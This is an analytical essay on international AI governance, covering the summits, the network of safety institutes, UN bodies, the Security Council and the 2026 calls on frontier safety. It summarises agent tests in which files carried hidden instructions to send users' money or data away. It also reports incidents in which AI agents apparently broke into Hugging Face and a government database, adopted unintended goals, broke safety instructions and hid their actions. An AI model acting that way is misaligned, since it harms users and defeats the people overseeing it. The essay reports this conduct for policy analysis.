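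Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". It asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure whether models could assist with cyberattacks or weapons, or act dangerously on their own. But of the three subjects it wanted on the next agenda, it listed making sure that democracies lead in AI first, ahead of security risks and the effect on jobs.

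Investment seems to have taken much of the space that safety lost on the Paris summit's agenda. RUSI found discussion of current harms notably muted, and the director of the digital-rights group EDRI told Hersey that the summit had ignored the harm AI does to people and the environment. These criticisms weaken eTrade for all's defence of the shift as a leap forward, away from speculative long-term risks and towards immediate ones.

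### New Delhi

Delegates from more than 100 countries came to the AI Impact Summit, the first in the series hosted by a Global South country. India announced infrastructure pledges of more than $250 billion, and TIME called the event as much a trade fair as a venue for diplomacy.

The declaration adopted by the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. Only one, "Secure and Trusted AI", is close to the summits' original subject. Its two short paragraphs recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and welcome a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and nothing in it concerns weapons, loss of control or frontier models.

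The AI companies also made new pledges to share anonymised findings on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy. IAPS judged these pledges a retreat from the Seoul commitments. Meanwhile, several of the companies' leaders were predicting very powerful systems within years. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

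The United States signed this time. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who led the US delegation, called the move from talk of "safety" to "action" and then "impact" clearly positive, though he suspected that it was mostly cosmetic. He also said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the US endorsement as noteworthy after the refusal in Paris. The wording helps explain the endorsement. The Indian text omits the words "inclusive", "diversity" and "sustainable", which the Americans had disliked in Paris, and its endorsers promised to work together "while respecting national sovereignty".

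Britain signed too, which casts some doubt on its explanation for not signing in Paris, since the New Delhi text addresses the harder questions of national security even less. One clear difference is that this time the United States also signed.

Switzerland will host the next summit, and the New Delhi endorsers left it no work on frontier safety to finish.

### Whether growth caused the change

The timing supports the case against widening. Between Seoul and Paris, the number of signatories roughly doubled and the text stopped mentioning catastrophic risks. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), an analysis that looked ahead to Paris, had warned that inviting more than 90 countries would bring legitimacy but make concrete results harder. It suggested that a core group of leading AI nations might steer the series and decide whom to admit.

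But the Paris statement looks more like agenda capture, by a host who regarded one subject as science fiction and cared about several others, than a text weakened by consensus among many parties. Drafters seeking consensus should have removed whatever any important party disliked, yet they left in passages on gender equality, multilateral bodies and sustainable development. Transformer had reported before the summit that this emphasis might lead the United States not to sign, and the version of 7 February kept it. The statement then lost its most important potential signatory over these commitments.

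France also chose the guest list. A government that wanted to present its AI industry to investors had a reason both to invite 1,000 people and to keep catastrophic risks off the agenda, so the host's aims may explain both the larger summit and the change of subject. The G7 had already dropped the same risks without adding members.

New Delhi fits the dilution story better. India's IT minister had more than 70 signatories by 20 February and hoped to pass 80, and Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) described the text as still unpublished the next day. The total was 88 by 21 February, and three more countries had joined by the 24th, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). A host pursuing a large number has reason to leave out anything a government might object to. The security paragraphs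 did not weaken during that final push, because their final wording was already in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft of 10 February with blanks for the list of countries. The drafters may still have written them with many signatories in mind.

Even so, nothing suggests that the newcomers objected to safety. Of the 89 countries, 63 had not been at Bletchley, but 21 of those belong to the EU, which had signed the Bletchley text. Most of the other 42 are developing countries. Several developing countries that attended the early summits, including Indonesia, Kenya, the Philippines and Rwanda, had signed the Seoul statement on weapons and human oversight. The public objection came from the United States, a founding member, which denounced "speculative risks" from the platform and had refused to sign the previous text.

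The change of US government therefore explains much more about New Delhi than about Paris. President Trump had been in office for ten days at the time of the French draft of 30 January, and Bouverot's views were her own. A year later, India needed American consent to avoid another embarrassing gap in the list of signatories, and the text it produced is close to what Kratsios wanted.

Competition with China probably changed what leaders wanted to discuss more than what they were willing to sign. Hersey argued that the Paris summit turned the conversation from shared dangers to a contest between "democratic" and "autocratic" AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had sharpened that contest weeks earlier by releasing a strong model. The Chinese side was not very interested in the shared dangers either. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, told the lead author of the safety report that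 it was very long and that she had read only the first 100 of its 400 pages in translation. However, the rivalry was already intense in 2023, when both governments signed at Bletchley, so it cannot explain the change alone.

Breadth gained the series its most valuable signature, China's at Bletchley, by including a rival in a group of 28, which a coalition of the willing would not have done. The later expansion gave many more developing countries a place, which strengthened the series' claim to legitimacy. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* agreed that Paris had included these countries but found little in the declaration about their problems. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* went further, arguing that solidarity and societal impact had never been central to the agendas and that New Delhi had sidelined them altogether. The endorsers at New Delhi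 "take note" of a charter on access to AI resources, which commits nobody to provide any. Frontier safety lost its place on the agenda, and the newcomers gained little in exchange.

### A technical network of ten

The summits also produced a much smaller body. In the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the ten countries and the EU whose leaders signed the declaration at Seoul pledged to set up and link AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Canada then created institutes, and the EU gave the task to its AI Office, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*.

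The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined although its leader did not sign the Seoul agreement. China is not a member, and the organisation it presented in Paris as its counterpart to the institutes works differently.

Members have published three joint tests, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports the second, which tested whether models' safeguards hold up in languages such as Cantonese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The third tested AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Singapore led a strand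 on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity.

For the Singapore strand, the institutes assembled 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. They translated the tasks from English into eight languages and gave them to two models. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. In a third group, the danger was part of ordinary work. For example, a user asked the agent to post a batch of tweets, one of which included a password. Refusing a harmless task counted as a failure, so a model could not score well by declining everything.

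Human annotators and two further models then marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. The institutes calculated how often each agent passed and how often each marking model disagreed with the humans. The disagreement rate matters because human marking is slow, and testers would like to know when a model can do it instead.

Seah and colleagues say that the scores were not the main point, and many of the lessons concern method. Few public tests for agents existed, so members had to convert questions written for chatbots into instructions to act. Using a language model to simulate the agent's tools gave different results from run to run, and they wrote the tools by hand to keep the languages comparable. They used one marking model in the second exercise and two in the third. These are modest advances, but every government that wants to test an agent will face the same problems, and sharing the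 solutions takes members little effort.

The subject matter was further from frontier safety priorities than the network's origins suggest, although cybersecurity is one of those priorities. Fraud and leaked passwords are serious but not catastrophic harms, and neither strand dealt with biological weapons or loss of control. The members may have begun with other subjects because testing whether models can help with weapons involves sensitive information that governments may not want to share with nine others.

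Even in a club of ten, members had unequal roles. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each member did in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from annotating results to writing ten fraud tasks of its own for the third test, and its staff were credited as co-authors, but no record shows that it ran a model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues object that contributing tasks does not enable a country to repeat a test or choose the next one. Some division of labour is sensible when few institutes have the computing power, and Kenya's part did grow. Still, a government that must trust Singapore's or Britain's results has gained less independence than its membership implies.

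In late 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The old name referred to "safety institutes", which no longer described two of the most important members. Britain had renamed its body the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit, and the US institute dropped "safety" from its title later in the year. The new name also suits an American administration that objects to safety talk but still wants to measure what models can do.

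The technical remit gave the work some protection. Hersey reported that the drafters in Paris removed a reference to the network from the summit statement, but the institutes ran their second test that month and their third five months later. The institutes had their own staff and a method to improve from one exercise to the next, so no summit host could cancel a test by choosing a different theme.

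It gave less protection against the members' own governments. The United States took no part in the July 2025 test, so the exercise lacked the institute closest to most of the leading developers. Washington kept testing models at home through its own agreements with developers. In a study published in November 2026, Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise after the third.

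## The United Nations

The G7, the summits and the network of institutes admit countries by invitation, but every state has a right to a seat at the United Nations. The General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each, and its resolutions on AI are not binding. Its texts largely omit frontier safety, as one would expect if more parties mean weaker texts. But the Assembly also created a panel of 40 scientists that has been blunter about loss of control than the G7 leaders or the New Delhi summit. The Security Council, which has 15 members and authority over all 193, has also taken up the subject.

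### Two resolutions and a compact

The United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. The members adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, after about three months of negotiation, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. It was about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and the link to development gave poorer countries a reason to support it. The members acknowledged that careless or malicious uses of AI were dangerous, but mostly because such uses could hold back development and harm human rights. They did not mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

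China proposed the second resolution, on helping developing countries build their capacity in AI. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July 2024, with the United States among more than 140 co-sponsors. It called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which many diplomats would have heard as a complaint about US limits on chip exports. The two rivals were able to back each other's texts within four months largely because neither text required them to do anything difficult.

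Both resolutions cover only non-military AI. This limit made consensus easier, since the states with the most advanced weapons programmes had no need to defend them. But it excludes any frontier model that a defence ministry builds or adapts, and people could lose control of a military system as easily as a commercial one. In December 2024 the Assembly addressed military AI in a separate resolution. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed it, and it mainly asked states for their views.

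World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Sweden and Zambia led the talks on the Compact. Just Security (2024) described the Pact as a non-binding agreement with 56 "actions". On the day of adoption, Russia tried to add a paragraph to the Pact against UN interference in states' domestic affairs, and the Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it. A single objector therefore cannot always limit a universal text to what it will accept, at least when the text is not binding and the other states are impatient.

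In the Compact, governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, and asked for options on a global fund. The UN AI Advisory Body, a group of experts that the Secretary-General convened in October 2023, had recommended all three in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The experts had also recommended an exchange for technical standards, a network for training officials, a framework for data and a small AI office. They did not recommend an international agency with powers of inspection, although they thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

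Member states took another eleven months to agree on how the two bodies would work. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The mandate excludes military AI. The Dialogue cannot negotiate rules, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that it ends only in a summary by its two co-chairs. The panel may assess evidence but may not tell governments what to do.

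The resolution gives the Dialogue seven subjects, which the UN grouped into four themes:

- the opportunities and implications of AI
- AI divides, meaning gaps between countries in access and capacity
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, together with the compatibility of different countries' rules
- human rights, transparency and human oversight

Catastrophic misuse would fall under the safety theme, and loss of control under either safety or human oversight. The organisers put open-source software and open models under the AI divides theme, as a way of widening access. Some governments would have put them under safety because of the risks of publicly released model weights.

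The consensus of 2025 did not last. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

### What Geneva agreed on

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists delegations from 163 countries, so 30 member states were absent. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, gives higher figures of more than 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states. By either count, the meeting was far larger than the Bletchley summit.

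The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had spent six months consulting and received over 1,500 written submissions. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Companies, academics and campaigners had no vote on the outcome, but their priorities cast some doubt on the idea that opening a forum to more participants crowds out safety, since the pressure towards other subjects here came from states.

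Those states agreed on little else. EJIL: Talk! compared the delegations' written statements and found no reference to human rights in those of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI "grounded in international human rights law". The one recurring theme was access to the technology. The analysis concluded that access, and the capacity to govern it, was the subject on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

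The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a child safety pledge and asked for every AI data centre to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which are outside the Dialogue's mandate.

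The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the summary's four "areas of emerging convergence", which total about 170 words.

| Area of convergence | Approximate words | Matching theme on the agenda | Frontier safety priorities named |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's promise, weighed against its risks | 43 | Opportunities and implications | None |
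| Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills | 47 | AI divides | None |
| Human rights, especially protecting children | 22 | Human rights and oversight | None |
| The need for cooperation, and the UN's place in it | 58 | Compatibility of rules, half of the safety theme | None |

Of the four agenda themes, only safe, secure and trustworthy AI lacks its own area of convergence. The list of convergence areas includes only the less contentious half of that theme, on making countries' rules compatible. It mentions "risks" once, without specifying which, and does not mention human oversight.

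The list records what the co-chairs thought nearly everyone accepted, so it understates how much time delegates spent on safety. Safety was the subject of one of the four thematic discussions, and the UN's recording, *Thematic discussion 3*, lasts almost three hours. According to eTrade for all, speakers on safety at the Dialogue complained that developers often build safeguards without evidence that they work, and wanted safeguards to cover a system's whole life, not only its training. Civil-society groups asked for the summary to include several prohibitions, among them a ban on AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse (CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*). None became an area of convergence.

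*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, found that child protection stood out among the forum's recurring themes. Three weeks before the forum, the G7 had devoted a whole declaration to child safety at Evian. Since a club of seven and a forum of 193 both chose the subject, differences in membership cannot explain the choice. The most likely reason is that hardly any government would want to oppose child protection.

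### A panel that named the danger

The UN's scientific panel on AI is a small body inside a universal one. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and an independent review chose them from more than 2,600 candidates in every region. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subjects, including economics, human rights and culture, with security and the environment combined as one subject.

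The panel's broad scope did include catastrophe, as Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reported. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and said that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, whether on their own or in the hands of malicious users. The panel also estimated that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. Bengio's co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, doubted that the forces driving AI would deliver its promised benefits. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

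Delegations in Geneva did little with the warning. The European Union's representative called for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, while the American speaker kept to the subject of adoption and growth. EJIL: Talk! found many requests for some coordination in the written statements, but very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security. Officials and experts were divided at a private discussion later that month, which Tanner and colleagues summarised. Some thought the report had moved the UN's conversation beyond capacity-building and into safety, while others had found the debate abstract.

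In September the panel published the first of its briefs. It had planned to cover the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, but this brief was about the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises it. The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long thought that this would require three conditions: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. Bengio said all three "came together in a real system, not a laboratory".

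The panel's simplest explanation was that someone had neglected ordinary cybersecurity. Its more serious explanation was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If so, a safeguard that works today may fail once an agent understands it well enough to plan around it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety. It suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Security Council's responsibility.

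Forty experts from every region agreed on this within about two months of the incident, when 163 delegations had not agreed to mention the subject. The panel's small size helps explain the difference, and so does its mandate, since its members speak for no government and their findings commit nobody to act. The arrangement gives frontier safety some protection because the panel must present its findings at every Dialogue. A host with other interests therefore cannot easily remove them from the programme, as the French organisers removed the Seoul pledges in Paris.

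### The case for a universal forum

In 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body counted the members of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, among them the OECD's principles, the G7's ministerial statement and the Bletchley Declaration. Only seven countries, the members of the G7, belonged to all of them. Another 118 belonged to none, most of them in the Global South. More countries would be counted today, because 89 endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but endorsing a declaration at the end of a summit gives a government little say over the text.

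Countries object to rules written by others for practical reasons as well as pride. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, compares AI with international tax and debt. In both areas, many poorer countries live under arrangements that others designed and are now trying to renegotiate them at the UN. They have found these arrangements very hard to change, so they see an early part in AI governance as a precaution against a new dependency. ITU similarly says that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in designing the rules.

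There is also a practical argument, strongest for the frontier safety priorities. An attacker who wants help with a pathogen can work from any country with an internet connection, buy materials in a second and release the result in a third. Rules in the countries that build the models will not stop someone using a copy of a public model. Other governments would have to control laboratory supplies, share intelligence, prosecute offenders and report incidents, and a club cannot order them to do so. They will probably do it more willingly, and better, if the rules take account of their circumstances. This is the weakest-link problem as seen from the places where the harm might begin.

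It is harder to establish whether inclusion makes parties more likely to comply, and some of the better evidence concerns individuals rather than states. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) had volunteers play a game in which each could gain by letting the other down. The volunteers then voted on whether to introduce a fine for doing so. The computer followed the vote in some groups and made the decision itself in others. The same fine produced more cooperation when the group had chosen it. Everyone voted before learning whose decision would count, so the researchers could rule out that groups choosing fines were simply more cooperative to begin with.

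Field evidence is consistent with this. In *Irrigation and Cooperation* (2000), the economist Pranab Bardhan studied 48 irrigation communities in southern India. Canals were in worse repair where farmers believed that a local elite had made the rules, and farmers who believed that most of them had made the rules thought their neighbours complied better. The study cannot show whether shared rule-making led to cooperation or the reverse, since villages that get on well may find it easier both to write rules together and to maintain their canals.

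Neither result transfers easily to states. Governments change, and a minister may feel no loyalty to a rule that a predecessor helped write. Comparing treaties does not settle the question either, because inclusive forums may write easier rules, the problem Downs and colleagues identified. The ozone treaty is encouraging, but developing countries gained seats on the fund's committee at the same time as they gained the money, so the effect of the seats alone is unknown. Participants in the Dialogue also have less say than the volunteers or the farmers had, because they can speak but have no rule to vote on.

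### Slow, shallow and short of expertise

Critics of the UN route expect states to agree only on what all of them can accept, and the areas of convergence support them. The Center on International Cooperation, which favours the Dialogue, accepts that the inclusiveness behind its legitimacy also makes substantive agreement difficult. The Center's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs admitted views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

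The Dialogue is also slow. Governments agreed to create it in September 2024, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Governments could give it stronger powers at the review of the Global Digital Compact, due that September. If the panel's estimate of progress holds, the software tasks that AI agents can manage will become four to eleven times larger in the fourteen months between the Geneva meeting and the review. The G7 wrote the Hiroshima code much faster, but small groups can fail to produce a result, as when the Seoul ministers let their work on thresholds lapse.

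The Dialogue may not last, either. The Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, whereas the panel has a three-year term. Oweke expects the review to decide whether to renew both bodies, and sees outcomes ranging from negotiations on a legal instrument to the end of the UN's mandate on AI.

Expertise is another weakness. The UN has no laboratory that tests frontier models, and the panel largely relies on what developers, national institutes and other researchers disclose. Participants in the July discussion complained that outsiders can see little of how developers manage risk internally, beyond what companies choose to publish. A universal forum could write a sensible rule about testing whether models help people make biological weapons, but have no way to check whether anyone followed it. National institutes could do the checking for the UN, but most member states don't have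 one.

The position of the United States may matter more than any of this. It voted against the panel's membership, sent no senior official to Geneva, and rejects global governance of AI on principle. Without US support, a universal text would have little of the reach that matters, as happened with the Paris statement. Several of the experts in July thought the General Assembly would achieve little of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem.

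Defenders of universal forums usually argue that such a forum can host a narrow track, in which a smaller group works on one subject and reports back to everyone. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a framework for evaluating frontier AI within the Dialogue, months before the Geneva meeting. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, argued that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult member states and seek "common understandings on priority areas", which gives governments a formal opportunity to propose frontier safety as one of those areas.

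A narrow track would still need a majority of governments to want it, and governments put capacity-building first. ITU's experience shows that small groups inside the UN may also put other issues ahead of frontier risk. In July, it launched a commission of about 44 members, including presidents and the heads or senior executives of companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. At its first meeting, the commission prioritised the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. That is a worthy cause, but these members were also well placed to discuss frontier risk if they had chosen to.

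The most promising bargain is probably one in which building capacity also improves safety. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in India, told the Geneva meeting that the lack of capacity for oversight was one of the least discussed AI divides. Developing countries, eTrade for all reported, need help with evaluating models, setting standards for what they buy and reporting incidents. A fund that trained and paid evaluators would count as development aid for recipients and as safety spending for donors. The ozone fund rested on a similar exchange. No state has yet offered money on those terms, however, and such a fund would not by itself restrain any frontier developer.

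### The Security Council

The Security Council has features of both a club and a universal body. It has 15 members, five of which (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and can veto a decision. If nine members vote in favour and no permanent member votes against, the Council can declare a threat to international peace and impose duties on every UN member. No other forum in which governments discuss AI has that power. The permanent members include the two leading AI powers, China and the United States.

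The presidency of the Security Council passes to a different member every month, and Britain, the United States and South Korea each used their turn to raise AI. Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023, and the United States held the second in December 2024 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). South Korea held an open debate in September 2025, at which speakers called AI a "double-edged sword" and discussed subjects from development to weapons (UN).

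On 23 September 2026, France's foreign minister chaired a ministerial meeting of the Security Council on AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) called it the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The French argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's remit. Nineteen months earlier, the organiser of France's AI summit had dismissed catastrophic risks as science fiction. The summer's incidents probably did more to change the French position than any difference between the two forums. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

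Four outsiders briefed the Council: Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Bengio said the Council faced a threat that "none can contain alone" (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). He warned of catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power, and called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026)). He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

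Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities and said companies should not build systems unless they had strong evidence that they could keep those systems safe. Amodei's proposals suited a universal body better than most. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested systems for states to evaluate frontier models and verify one another's conduct.

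Governments were much further apart than the briefers. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, gave the other main positions. France wanted states to write common rules within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, called for government action on safety, transparency from companies and better protection against accidents. Russia's representative agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and be based on consensus.

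Three of the five vetoes therefore belong to governments that either have very different reasons for resisting a strong text or show no evident wish to lead on one. The French move also shows how short the Council's attention can be. Two months later it met on AI again, but to discuss drones, targeting and disinformation. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) quotes Guterres telling ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future". Autonomous weapons are a serious matter and within the Council's mandate, but they are a different problem from an agent that evades its developers. The Council's presidency changes every month, so no one keeps it focused on either problem.

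Some frontier safety priorities would fare better than others in a Security Council vote. The permanent members would give up little by backing a rule to keep AI-assisted biological weapons away from terrorists, because it would mainly restrict other people. A binding rule on loss of control would have to limit what developers in the United States and China may build, and either government could veto it.

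The Council has passed a rule of the easier kind before. In resolution 1540 of 2004, its 15 members unanimously required every state to adopt and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. This was quick and required no ratification, but critics complained that 15 governments were legislating for 191. Two years later, 62 states had not submitted their first report on carrying it out, most of them in Africa, the Caribbean and the South Pacific. Resentment may have contributed, but many of these governments had few officials to spare for a problem that seemed remote. A similar rule on AI and biological weapons would fall to the same ministries, and it would need to come with money and trained staff if the Council wanted more than a reporting requirement.

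## The Call for Control and the Paris Call, autumn 2026

The Security Council can bind every state, but it can do little about loss of control if the United States or China objects. A government that does not want to wait for them can write its own text and invite others to sign. Two groups did this in the autumn of 2026. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, two days before the Council's ministerial meeting on AI, and France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security seven weeks later. Both groups were made up of willing members, whatever their weight in the AI industry.

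### Three demands

The first initiative came from Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, gave better control of AI as Støre's aim. The short text, which appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), begins with recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The leaders then made three demands:

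1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can obtain expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

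Nearly the whole text is about human control. The leaders touched on cyberattacks through the break-ins, but did not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They also left out jobs, energy and most of the other subjects in the declarations of the Paris and New Delhi summits.

The Call's only other concern was access. It sought stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI" and included help with evaluation in its second demand. At the UN's Geneva Dialogue in July, gaps in capacity had become an area of convergence, but safety had not. The Call made the same concern part of a demand about safety, and Kenya and South Africa signed it. A group can therefore include developing countries and stay focused on safety, at least when those countries chose to join for that reason.

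The signatories promised little themselves. They addressed the first demand to companies, but only governments can make a test mandatory, and none of the signatories committed to passing a law. The third demand is only that states "explore" an institution. The group is a normative club in Falkner's sense, as the G7's Climate Club mostly is.

On 21 September the list had leaders or foreign ministers of 20 states and the president of the European Commission. Eleven of the states are in Europe, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list stayed open, and a day later *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission.

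Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline. France was absent even though its foreign minister was about to chair the Security Council's discussion of the same dangers. According to the UN scientific panel, the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The Call's signatories must have less than a tenth, because other absent countries have supercomputers too. Of the 16 companies that first signed the Seoul commitments, only three have their headquarters in a state on the September list: Cohere in Canada, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

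### States and companies in one text

President Emmanuel Macron's meeting on 9 November included some of the companies that the Call had only addressed. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), around 50 people took part, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also took part, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call.

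The lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day, names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups, and adds that the statement was still open and the list still changing. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, bringing the number of states to nine. It names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list has the same nine and Sakana AI.

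The Dutch and Canadian versions also differ in wording. Both describe an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version adds verification, as does the French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Verification would let rivals trust one another's promises, but none of the versions specifies who would verify what.

The Paris Call covers all the frontier safety priorities, unlike the Call for Control. Its signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They wanted it to focus on misuse for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build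 a public repository of testing tools.

The developers also promised "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down operations "within their control", even while a model is in training or in use only inside the company. This matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a rule that applied only after a model's release would not have covered it. Hugging Face signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI.

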